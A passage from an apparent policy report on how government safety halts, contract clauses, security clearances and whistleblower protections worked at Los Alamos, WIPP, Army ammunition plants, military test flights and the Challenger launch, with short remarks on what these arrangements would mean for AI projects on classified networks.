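McMillan told employees that a pause of less than a year wouldn't significantly affect the laboratory's work. His staff had to review about 300 procedures, check that each could be done as written, and add the criticality limits. McMillan or a senior manager then approved each activity separately. In November 2013 he delegated approval of some work with small amounts of plutonium, up to 520 grams, according to a status report that NNSA sent to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

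The restart was slow because it required criticality safety engineers, and the lack of them had made the work unsafe. Such engineers take about a year and a half to qualify and up to five years to become proficient. The laboratory borrowed engineers from other sites and brought back retirees as mentors.

In May 2014 the board challenged the restart plan. *DNFSB Raises Questions about Efforts to Restart Operations at LANL'S PF-4* (Jacobson, 2014) reports that NNSA had told the board the laboratory would do new criticality evaluations for the riskier operations before resuming them, but the laboratory no longer planned to. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz also flew to Los Alamos that year and told McMillan that he was not entirely satisfied with how some senior managers had reacted.

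By September 2014, McMillan's approval alone was no longer enough to restart work at the laboratory. NNSA told the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that every process still shut down would need a formal readiness assessment. The contractor would assess jobs such as welding and assembly, and a federal team would assess more hazardous ones, such as purifying plutonium at high temperature. It isn't clear why the laboratory had already been able to resume 14 kinds of work through the director's own process.

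The federal assessments took another two years. Teams reviewed machining in the summer of 2015 and work on warhead cores that November, according to the Department of Energy's *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016). The high-temperature work had to wait until September 2016, when the team found that the rules for placing a tube above molten plutonium weren't strict enough and had to be fixed first, according to Verhaagen and Plaue (2016), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending September 9, 2016*. In June 2017, four years after the pause began, NNSA still hadn't approved some work with liquid plutonium. The laboratory had 10 of the 27 criticality safety engineers it needed.

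An internal Los Alamos report estimated in 2013 that the idle facility was costing more than $1 million a day in lost productivity. The total is unknown, and the daily cost presumably fell as work resumed. The laboratory also missed 29 planned tests of warhead cores.

The contractor was Los Alamos National Security, which later lost the laboratory contract to Triad. In 2016 it earned $10.7 million of the $14.4 million in fees available for the area that included making and testing warhead cores. NNSA said the laboratory had "exceeded expectations" in preparing to resume full operations, so the company was earning a fee for recovering from a halt that its own staffing had made necessary.

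NNSA promised to investigate why it and the laboratory had let the problem go on for so long. The warnings had been in writing for years, and both had the authority to act on them.

### The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, 2014

The pause at PF-4 didn't cover the part of Los Alamos that packed old radioactive waste. In December 2013 workers there filled a drum with waste containing nitrate salts and a wheat-based cat litter meant to soak up liquid. Nitrate salts can react with organic material, such as the litter, and give off heat. The drum went to the repository near Carlsbad, where it burst on 14 February 2014.

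Some of the contaminated air escaped through an exhaust duct. Twenty-one people had low levels of radioactive material in their bodies, and monitors detected traces of plutonium and americium beyond the site, according to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015).

Several organizations had a chance to stop the drum. The packing procedure at Los Alamos should have ruled out the mixture, but it called for an organic absorbent. Investigators for the Department of Energy (DOE) blamed the contractor for failing to understand and apply the state's waste permit and the controls set by DOE's Carlsbad office. They also blamed NNSA's Los Alamos office and the national DOE program responsible for this kind of waste for not making sure that the packing procedures were adequate. Workers at the repository could not see inside the sealed drum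 and had to rely on the paperwork from Los Alamos.

People in one part of Los Alamos already had reason to know about this type of hazard when people in another part wrote it into a procedure. In 1994, DOE banned the use of organic cheesecloth to clean up plutonium spills because the two react readily. In 2003, a reaction involving plutonium, acid and cheesecloth at PF-4 caused two workers to inhale plutonium.

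The repository's ventilation system should have limited the damage, but in 2008 it lost its classification as safety equipment, so it no longer had to meet the standard for protecting workers from a radioactive accident. The repository's contractor, DOE headquarters and the Carlsbad office all missed the mistake, according to NucNet's *WIPP Report Says Radioactive Release Was Preventable*.

The repository stayed closed for almost three years, until a limited restart in January 2017. The restart was still pending earlier that month, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2017), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. DOE first had to complete readiness reviews and satisfy New Mexico, which issues the repository's waste permit. The accident cost the government more than $1 billion in cleanup and other expenses, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

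NNSA withheld about 90 percent of the fee that Los Alamos National Security could have earned that year. New Mexico used its permits to seek penalties over both sites, and DOE settled by agreeing to fund more than $70 million in state projects, mostly roads and water systems. These penalties were far heavier than those the University of California had faced in 2005, but the government still bore most of the cost of the accident.

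### Why the halts came late, or went wrong

At the repository, nobody with the power to stop the drum recognized the hazard in time. Giving more people the right to halt work probably wouldn't have helped. Someone who knew enough chemistry to understand the danger, and who was independent of the people who wrote the packing procedure, needed to read it. P reactor had a similar problem before its restart, when nobody thought about the tritium decaying in the core.

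When the readings at P reactor went wrong, the operators told their supervisor, and a federal team later recommended a shutdown, but neither warning led directly to a halt. At PF-4, experts had been raising the alarm for years, but the building closed only after a call from the acting head of NNSA. Engineers who made the same argument at lower levels had less success. The dispute over Rocky Flats is partly about whether DOE employees knew about the violations, as the grand jury believed.

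The 2004 halt, by contrast, was too broad and stopped hundreds of activities that posed little risk. Such a halt is expensive and unpopular, and may make the next director slower to call one. The memory of 2004 could have contributed to McMillan's reluctance in 2013, though there is no evidence that it did.

Restarts went wrong when the person who approved them wasn't the person who understood the hazard. DOE formally approved P reactor's second restart but had left the technical judgment to DuPont. At PF-4, the director, NNSA and the safety board disagreed about what the laboratory had to prove, and the requirements changed after more than a year. The rules for the 2004 restart were much clearer, because each activity had a risk level and everyone knew who had to sign.

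These five cases can't show how often halting work is effective, because each was serious enough to attract investigators and most halts are not. If a technician halts a job for ten minutes and prevents an accident, the only record may be a line in a logbook. GAO mentions other halts from the same period that drew far less attention. The Stanford Linear Accelerator Center closed for about five months after an electrical injury in October 2004. Lawrence Livermore stopped work in its plutonium facility in January 2005 and began resuming it that October.

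To calculate a success rate, DOE would need to count every stop and every dangerous job that should have been stopped but wasn't. Many of those jobs go unnoticed because no accident follows. DOE also can't know what a halt prevented. PF-4 had no chain reaction in 2013, but that might also have been true if McMillan had kept it open.

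## How do defense and space contracts divide the power to halt?

A company can't test-fly a military aircraft until a government official approves the flight in writing, and if it flies without approval, it may have to pay for any crash. At Army ammunition plants, by contrast, production continues until someone orders a halt, and the contractor normally gets time to fix a safety violation before that happens. At NASA, a contractor could in practice prevent a space shuttle launch by advising against it. Morton Thiokol advised against launching Challenger the night before its last flight in 1986, but withdrew its advice after NASA officials challenged it.

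### Army ammunition plants

Defense contracts that involve explosives normally include a clause from DFARS, the Department of Defense (DoD) supplement to the FAR. The clause, *Safety Precautions for Ammunition and Explosives* (2023), requires the contractor to follow a DoD safety manual, which covers matters such as the distance between explosives and occupied buildings. At a government-owned plant, the contracting officer may replace the manual with the Army's or the plant's own explosives rules, according to DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 23*. The deviation rewrote the surrounding regulations from 1 February 2026 but left the explosives clause unchanged.

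If the contractor breaks the rules, the contracting officer notifies it, and the contractor has 30 days to correct the violation unless the officer sets a different deadline. If the contractor misses the deadline, the government can order it to stop all or part of the work. The contractor can't resume until the officer tells it that the correction is satisfactory.

The contractor pays for the correction unless the contract provides otherwise. It gets no extra money or time for the halt unless the contracting officer later decides that the contractor had been following the rules. A contractor probably shouldn't count on that decision, because the officer would be admitting that their own order was a mistake.

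Unlike DOE's safety clause, the explosives clause doesn't let the contracting officer stop work at once because of imminent danger. She could presumably set a deadline of an hour, or use a general stop-work order if the contract includes one, though the contractor could then claim its extra costs. She can also pull government employees out of the plant while the contractor is violating a safety requirement. That might delay deliveries if government inspectors have to accept the ammunition.

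An accident doesn't automatically stop production either. On 11 April 2017 an explosion killed a worker at the Lake City plant. It happened in a building where the operator, Orbital ATK, mixed the explosive for primers, the small charges that fire a cartridge. After an accident like this, the explosives clause requires the contractor to notify the contracting officer immediately, investigate and submit a written report, so the first investigator may be the company whose procedures failed. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, can also inspect private employers at Army plants, but it needs a court order to stop imminently dangerous work.

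The Army's safety specialists have more power before the Army signs a contract than after. To waive any of the manual's mandatory requirements before the award, the contracting officer needs approval from both the specialists and the head of her contracting organization. If the contractor asks for a waiver once work is under way, DoD requires her only to consider the specialists' recommendations before she decides. Yet a plant with orders to fill is probably under more pressure to cut corners than a company that is still bidding.

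The rule for subcontractors is narrower still. The main contractor must be able to stop a subcontractor's work over a serious safety problem that the subcontractor hasn't corrected or that keeps recurring, if the problem might create an imminent hazard to Defense Department personnel, to property or to performance of the contract. That list doesn't include the subcontractor's own workers, although the clause separately makes the main contractor responsible for public safety.

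The contractor can shut down a production line itself, and a DFARS clause makes it responsible for safety no matter how often the government inspects. But the clause doesn't promise the contractor more time or money for a shutdown. A plant manager who stops a line because something seems wrong may have to explain a late delivery without a government order to cite as the reason.

### Test flights of military aircraft

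Aircraft makers often fly planes that the government already owns or is about to receive. While the company has them, the government self-insures them under DFARS's *Ground and Flight Risk* (2023). This is meant to save the cost of commercial premiums and encourage safe operations, according to DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 28*.

The government covers a flight only if an official called the government flight representative has approved the flight and its crew in writing. The representative also administers the armed services' joint regulation on how contractors operate aircraft, which the company must follow from the day it wins the contract. According to DFARS's *PGI 228.370-2 General*, contracting officers must ask for technical advice when they first invite bids, so that there is enough time to assign a representative.

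The clause doesn't require the representative to give a reason for withholding approval. A representative who is unsure can keep the aircraft on the ground by not signing, even if nobody has proved that the flight is dangerous or noticed a problem.

If an approved flight ends in a crash, the company normally pays at most $200,000, or 20 percent of the price of the aircraft or the contract if that is less. For a fighter worth $80 million, $200,000 is a quarter of one percent of the loss. If the flight wasn't approved, the government wouldn't cover the loss, and the company could owe the full $80 million. The government also wouldn't reimburse the company for deaths, injuries or property damage on the ground, even if another part of the contract promised to. The company might still have legal defenses against the victims' claims.

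The contracting officer can also take the cover away if the company's managers have failed to follow the joint regulation, for example by ignoring approved procedures or keeping aircraft in a hangar without proper fire protection. She first sends a notice with a deadline, and the company must fix the problem even if it disagrees. If it misses the deadline, it bears the entire risk of losing the aircraft and can't charge the government for any insurance it buys instead. Once the company reports the fix, she has three days to say whether the cover will resume.

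Losing the cover gives a company good financial reason to stop flying, though it isn't formally an order to stop. Few companies would want to keep flying an $80 million aircraft at their own expense, so the government doesn't have to physically prevent a takeoff.

This arrangement has gaps. The government doesn't pay for damage caused by "workmanship errors," such as a mechanic doing a routine task incorrectly, so a company can obey every instruction and still owe the full cost of an aircraft. The clause also doesn't apply to the cheapest small drones. And once a flight is approved, the company has little money at stake in whether the aircraft comes back. DoD says the contractor's share of the loss encourages safe operation, but $200,000 is a small sum to a company that builds fighters. Safety therefore depends mostly on the approval, which is only as good as the representative's understanding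 of the aircraft.

The representative may have some independence from the service that ordered the aircraft. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) oversees many of these contracts for the armed services, and it is part of the Department of Defense but not of the service that placed the order. Its staff follow DCMA's *Aircraft Operations*, a manual that took effect in January 2026.

### The Challenger launch

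The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped. Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that Thiokol had advised against the launch and then reversed itself.

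In July 1985, after finding that a primary O-ring had failed on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a kind of halt, a constraint on further launches. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, had imposed the constraint and could also waive it, and he waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

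On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. They feared that cold, stiff O-rings would be too slow to seal the joints at ignition. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the site, asked them to prepare a recommendation and told them it should be an engineering decision, not one for program managers.

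After a first call at 5:45 p.m., NASA officials disagreed about whether Thiokol wanted a delay. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought it did and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program from Houston. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. and connected Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at about 53°F. Soot had blown past the first seal and turned the grease behind it black. Someone objected that the same thing had happened on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage had been much worse in the cold, but he couldn't quantify the risk. He said he and a colleague had been trying to get better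 data since October.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, and Kilminster also declined to recommend a launch.

Mulloy argued that the data didn't change NASA's reasons for believing the joint was safe. That evening he also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the shuttle might not be able to fly until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection.

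Thiokol probably had the power to stop the launch at that moment. Hardy had just said so, and earlier that evening Lovingood had told Reinartz that NASA shouldn't launch if Thiokol persisted.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favor of launching. The managers discussed tests in which O-rings had still sealed with large pieces cut out of them. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers.

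At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed it. Boisjoly later wrote in an account published by the Online Ethics Center that NASA accepted the new advice without any probing discussion.

McDonald, still at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He told them he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the boosters fly outside the temperatures NASA had approved them for. They replied that it wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his objections in an advisory capacity. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich around 11:30 p.m. about the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the issue belonged at his level and that Thiokol and Marshall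 had resolved it.

### Did NASA pressure Thiokol?

The people on the call gave different accounts. McDonald testified that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data because the recommendation wasn't acceptable. Mulloy denied this and pointed out that Thiokol had asked for the break. Mason said NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him.

Lund's explanation is the most revealing because he was the manager who changed his mind. Thiokol had always been required to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and Thiokol couldn't. He didn't notice until days later that the burden of proof had reversed.

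Nobody could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, told Boisjoly that if he had proved all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of them held.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer." It also found that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself, and that NASA had no system requiring every level of management to consider waivers. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, and Aldrich both said they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had known of them.

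The evidence for pressure is good, though it doesn't show that anyone threatened Thiokol's business. There was also an older cause, since the commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the flaw in the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. By January 1986 managers on both sides had approved many flights with damaged O-rings, and they may have found it easy to approve another even without much pressure.

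### NASA's technical authority

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, along with its crew of seven. Foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in August 2003 that the engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

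The board recommended an independent technical authority inside NASA, a group of engineers who would set technical requirements, decide on all waivers and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Under this system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint.

The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies. Such decisions had mattered in 1986. Aldrich testified that Marshall hadn't classified the O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no one wrote the reports that would have alerted his office.

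NASA set up its technical authority before it resumed shuttle flights in July 2005, and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials. A program manager now needs their formal agreement to accept a remaining safety risk. If the manager and the officials disagree, the dispute goes up through both the program's managers and the technical authority's own chain of command, and NASA's administrator can make the final decision.

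The system was seriously tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely that July.

Griffin might have been wrong, and the technical authority couldn't have stopped him. But he made the decision knowing about the objection and who had made it, unlike Aldrich and Moore in 1986.

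### Whose objection counts

| Arrangement | What the work needs in advance | The contractor's "no" | The government's "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition plant | A safety survey before the contract, then no daily approval | Stops the line, but with no promise of extra time or money | Binding, normally after a chance to correct the violation |
| Military test flight | Written approval of the flight and crew | Keeps the aircraft on the ground | Binding, and the company risks the full cost of a crash if it ignores it |
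| Shuttle launch in 1986 | The contractor's written certification and NASA's reviews | Effectively binding, but open to pressure | Binding |
| Shuttle launch after 2005 | The same, plus the technical authority's agreement on safety risks | The same, with a second group of officials to hear it | Binding, though the administrator can overrule the technical authority |

A contractor with a binding veto may still not use it. On 27 January, Thiokol's managers had an effective veto and gave it up, while the engineers who wanted to use it could only advise them. A formal veto would have changed nothing that night, because the same four managers would have decided whether to use it. The same problem could arise with AI companies that supply the military, if they depend on the government's business.

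The flight representative's signature protects against a different failure, in which the company wants to fly and the government has doubts. It might not have saved Challenger, because a representative who saw only Kilminster's signed recommendation would have had little reason to refuse. Marshall's director, William Lucas, was in roughly that position. He learned at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had opposed the launch, but he also saw the signed recommendation and didn't intervene. He told the commission he would have objected if he had known nearly all of Thiokol's engineers were against it.

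A second approval is worth little unless the person giving it hears from dissenting engineers before their managers settle the company's position. NASA's technical authority comes closest to this, because an engineer overruled by the program can appeal to someone else. The test-flight rules do more to make the company obey a government refusal. Neither the explosives clause nor the flight clause gives a contractor's engineers a way to take an objection past their own managers.

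## How do security clearances decide who can call for a halt?

An engineer on classified work can object only to a hazard that her clearance lets her see, and she can describe the details only to other people with clearance. The Department of Energy can suspend her clearance within days, and courts rarely examine its reasons. Laws against retaliation protect her clearance less well than they protect her job.

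### Clearances for people

DOE has two main clearances, Q and L. Q covers information up to top secret, including the design of nuclear weapons. L covers most information up to secret, but very little about weapon design. Applicants normally have to be US citizens. Even someone with a Q clearance may see only what she needs for her job, so a chemist at Los Alamos can't browse a colleague's weapons research.

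10 CFR Part 710, *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter*, contains the rules for taking a clearance away. The process starts when DOE receives unfavorable information about someone, such as an arrest. If the local security director recommends a suspension, a senior federal official has two working days to decide. A suspended employee can't see classified material or enter secure areas without an escort. DOE doesn't have to prove the employee is a risk, because it must resolve "any doubt" in favor of national security.

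The employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, who is a DOE lawyer. If each step took the full time allowed, the judge would rule after about six months, plus the time needed to prepare a transcript. These deadlines are only targets, and the employee gains nothing if DOE misses them.

The judge may not consider how losing the employee would affect her program. This stops DOE from overlooking a security risk because someone is useful, but it also means her value as a safety expert doesn't count. In 2013 the plutonium facility at Los Alamos had only one qualified criticality safety engineer. Under this rule, a judge reviewing that engineer's clearance would have had to ignore the shortage.

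Either side can appeal to a panel of three officials from DOE headquarters. The headquarters office responsible for the employee may choose one of them, so the office whose project she criticized might help decide her case. If she loses, she must wait at least a year before asking DOE to reconsider, and she then needs an offer of a job that requires a clearance.

DOE closes an employee's case without a decision if she no longer needs a clearance. A contractor could cause this by dismissing her or moving her to unclassified work.

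The regulation forbids officials from using clearance procedures to retaliate. An employee who suspects retaliation can ask DOE's inspector general to review the suspension of her clearance, and she can appeal the result to intelligence officials outside the department. But asking for a review doesn't pause her clearance case, and the work she was worried about can continue without her.

### Why courts rarely intervene

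The leading case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), was about a laborer's dismissal, not safety. Thomas Egan worked at a Navy base in Washington State that repaired submarines carrying nuclear weapons. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, which included convictions for assault and illegal possession of a gun. It then dismissed him because every job at the base required a clearance. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals.

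The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could check whether Egan's job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures, but could not decide whether he deserved the clearance. The Court wrote in its opinion, published by FindLaw, that no one has a "right" to a clearance and that officials should err on the side of denial. They may also refuse one for reasons unrelated to a person's conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country.

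Officials often cite *Egan* as if it gave the president unchecked power over secret information. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a report for the Law Library of Congress, objected that the original question was only what Congress had intended. That reading is fair, but it has not helped employees much. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (OpenJurist), a defense contractor's employee argued that the government had revoked her clearance without due process. The trial court dismissed her lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court agreed in 1990.

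The law is less clear when the government denies a clearance for an unconstitutional reason, such as discrimination. FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* calls this a recurring source of confusion. An engineer who believes DOE suspended her clearance to silence a safety warning will probably have to persuade executive branch officials, because a court may refuse to hear her case.

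### Clearances for companies

A company needs a facility clearance before its employees can work with classified information. Under 32 CFR Part 117, the government looks into who owns and controls the company, and the company's senior manager and security officer need personal clearances.

The government also asks whether a foreign owner or investor could direct the company in a way that exposes classified information or disrupts a classified contract. If so, the company can't get a clearance until it reduces the risk. A board resolution may be enough if the foreign investor has a small stake. A foreign parent company may have to let cleared American citizens vote its shares.

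The government can revoke a facility clearance, which ends the company's access to classified work. If it did this to the contractor running a weapons laboratory, most of the work would stop, but there would be nobody to look after the plutonium. Revocation is more practical against a supplier. (The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is a separate measure that doesn't depend on the company's clearance.)

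### The uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, contractors ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary form. Most of the workers did not know what they were making. One woman in the laundry held each uniform up to an instrument and sent it back to be rewashed if the instrument clicked. She was checking for radiation, but according to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, she learned this only after the Army had used the bomb.

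Workers at Oak Ridge were in more danger. Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that the site kept getting its uranium measurements wrong and that the physicist Emilio Segrè asked to go there to help. The Army at first refused because it wanted to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos. When Segrè got in, he saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution, and they told him they would handle the purified uranium the same way.

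Army officials knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at sustaining a chain reaction. In a solution, perhaps a hundredth as much uranium could start a reaction that would kill people nearby. The officials didn't know this, and secrecy had kept the physicists who did know away from the plant.

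Feynman and a colleague, Robert Christy, worked out how much uranium could safely be in one place, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, sent Feynman to explain the results. Feynman found that the situation was even worse than Segrè had thought, because Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but missed another on the other side of the same wall. The workers could fix the problem fairly simply by spacing out the boxes and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the liquids.

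A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff at Oak Ridge safety rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman thought they couldn't follow the rules properly unless they understood them. On Oppenheimer's advice, he said that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations, and the engineers began to redesign the plants.

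Feynman told this story about 30 years later and liked to entertain an audience, so he may have embellished some details. *Searching for a response* (2019), a paper on his wartime work in electronics, also reports that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent nuclear accidents.

A right to stop dangerous work, like the one in today's Los Alamos contract, would not have helped the men with the tank, because they had no reason to think it was dangerous.

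### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer later lost his own clearance. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1949 it recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead with the bomb. In December 1953, when Oppenheimer was only a consultant, the commission suspended his clearance. The charges concerned his past ties to communists, but also his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

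A hearing board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, and in June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one. His lawyers could not see some of the evidence, and the FBI had been listening to his conversations with them. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She said in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) that the process had been flawed and had violated the commission's own regulations.

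The commission's majority said it relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not on his advice about the bomb. Other scientists could still see that the charges included his opposition to a weapon. The decision didn't prevent a halt, because the United States had already tested a hydrogen device in 1952. But Oppenheimer could no longer see what the weapons program was doing, so he could not warn anyone about its later work.

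DOE's current regulation gives employees more protection than Oppenheimer had. A judge may still rely on some secret statements that the employee can't challenge, but must take that disadvantage into account.

### Protection against retaliation

A contractor's employee who faces retaliation for reporting a safety problem can complain under DOE's own program, 10 CFR Part 708, or under a law that covers federal contractors generally, 41 USC 4712. Congress created the second option as a four-year trial in 2013 and made it permanent in December 2016. The table shows the differences between the two that GAO described in July 2016.

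| | DOE's program (Part 708) | Federal law (section 4712) |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a complaint | 90 days | 3 years |
| Who examines it | DOE's hearings office, in a formal proceeding | DOE's inspector general, who reports to the secretary |
| If DOE finds retaliation | It may order a remedy, but the employee can't enforce the order | It must order a remedy, and the employee can sue to enforce the order |
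| Right to sue the contractor | Unclear | Yes, if DOE refuses a remedy or takes more than 210 days |

GAO studied 87 complaints under DOE's program and found that employees were at a disadvantage. In a sample of 30 cases, 22 employees appeared to have no lawyer, while lawyers had prepared 26 of the contractors' responses. DOE generally reimbursed the contractor's legal costs unless the contractor lost.

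One employee complained that a contractor was letting people change classified drawings of nuclear weapons without the required approval. DOE's hearings office dismissed his case because it thought he had no plausible claim. The inspector general later confirmed that he was right about the drawings.

DOE had formally cited contractors for retaliation only twice in 20 years. In 2013 it decided that it could not treat retaliation over nuclear safety as a safety violation, although it had done so in both of those cases.

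DOE also had little idea how many employees were afraid to speak up, because it relied partly on surveys that the contractors ran. Only about 5 percent of employees responded to some of these surveys. At a waste treatment plant at Hanford, between 63 and 74 percent of respondents said they could raise concerns without fear, and the contractor took this as good news. Independent reviewers got similar results there and concluded that the problem needed attention.

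Even the people who handled complaints could be at risk. Sandra Black managed the employee concerns program for the main contractor at Savannah River. According to POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE Has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*, she alleged that the company retaliated against her for cooperating with GAO's auditors.

DOE has since carried out four of GAO's six recommendations. Since January 2017 it has been able to fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety. FEDweek reported that DOE also told its contract officials that a contractor isn't necessarily entitled to its legal costs even if it wins the case. GAO still lists one recommendation as open, which calls for independent checks on whether employees feel able to raise concerns, though it credits DOE with substantial progress.

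These protections are weaker when a clearance is involved, because they cover retaliation by the contractor, and DOE decides who holds a clearance. If DOE suspends an engineer's clearance, the contractor has to take her off classified work and can say it had no choice. Section 4712 generally doesn't penalize a contractor for obeying a binding order from an official with the authority to give it. The law also excludes contractors' work for intelligence agencies. DOE's intelligence office counts as one, so an AI project under that office might not be covered at all.

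Neither program allows an employee to share classified information with anyone who lacks a clearance. She can take a classified concern to the inspector general, or to cleared staff at GAO or in Congress, but she can't give the details to a state regulator, a journalist, or even her own lawyer if the lawyer has no clearance. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has cleared inspectors, but they have no authority over computing centers. In a highly classified project, almost everyone who could legally hear her concern might work for the project or for the department that wanted it finished.

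### What this would mean for AI

Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. Those who aren't citizens normally can't get a Q or L clearance, and DOE might refuse one to a naturalized citizen with close relatives in China. If the government moved a company's project onto a classified network, some of the people who had built the model could no longer work on it, and they might be the most likely to notice that it was behaving strangely.

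Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, would also need clearances, and an agency or a cleared company has to sponsor each applicant. The department running the project could therefore choose which evaluators saw the model, and an evaluator who wanted to be invited back might soften a critical report.

Companies whose models already run on classified networks, as OpenAI's do at Los Alamos, face a different problem. If a model there gave a dangerously wrong answer about a weapon component, the laboratory could not send the conversation to an OpenAI engineer who lacks a clearance. It could try to reproduce the fault with unclassified material, but the fault might not reappear.

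Cleared OpenAI staff could read the original conversation, but they could not describe the classified parts to uncleared colleagues training the next model. The company might keep selling a model with a fault that only a few people were allowed to discuss.

### The case for tight access

Wider access would also make it easier to steal the weights. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that working with AI companies already gives attackers more ways into the laboratories' research. Unreleased weights are valuable to countries that are behind in AI, and a thief can target whichever partner has the weakest security. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for outside users and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

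Theft would make a halt harder too, because DOE couldn't shut down a copy in another country.

Feynman recounts in his memoir that when his wife was dying, he borrowed a car from his friend Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos. Fuchs had been using the car to deliver secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain had vetted him before he came with the British team, so the screening had failed. The rules that kept people at Oak Ridge ignorant at least limited how much a spy there could learn.

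A project can often share information about a hazard without revealing everything else. The engineers at Oak Ridge needed to know how neutrons behave, but not how the bomb was designed. An evaluator can test a model over a controlled connection without being able to copy its weights, and a laboratory can give a company an unclassified summary of a failure. Some tests require direct access to the weights, though, and a summary may leave out the detail that explains the fault. Someone with a clearance also has to recognize the danger before deciding whom to tell. The colonel at Oak Ridge needed only five minutes to decide, but Segrè had already found the problem.

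## Who pays for an accident, and who pays for a halt?

The federal government pays most of the cost of both accidents and halts. The Price-Anderson Act requires DOE to cover its contractors' liability for nuclear accidents, even when a contractor was grossly negligent. When a laboratory halts dangerous work, DOE keeps reimbursing the laboratory's costs, and the contractor risks losing only part of its fee. An AI accident that involved no nuclear material would fall outside Price-Anderson, and it isn't clear who would pay for it.

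### Nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because it thought a private company probably couldn't pay for a large nuclear accident and might go bankrupt, leaving the victims with nothing. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents DOE contractors, still makes this argument. Congress also wanted companies to help develop nuclear technology.

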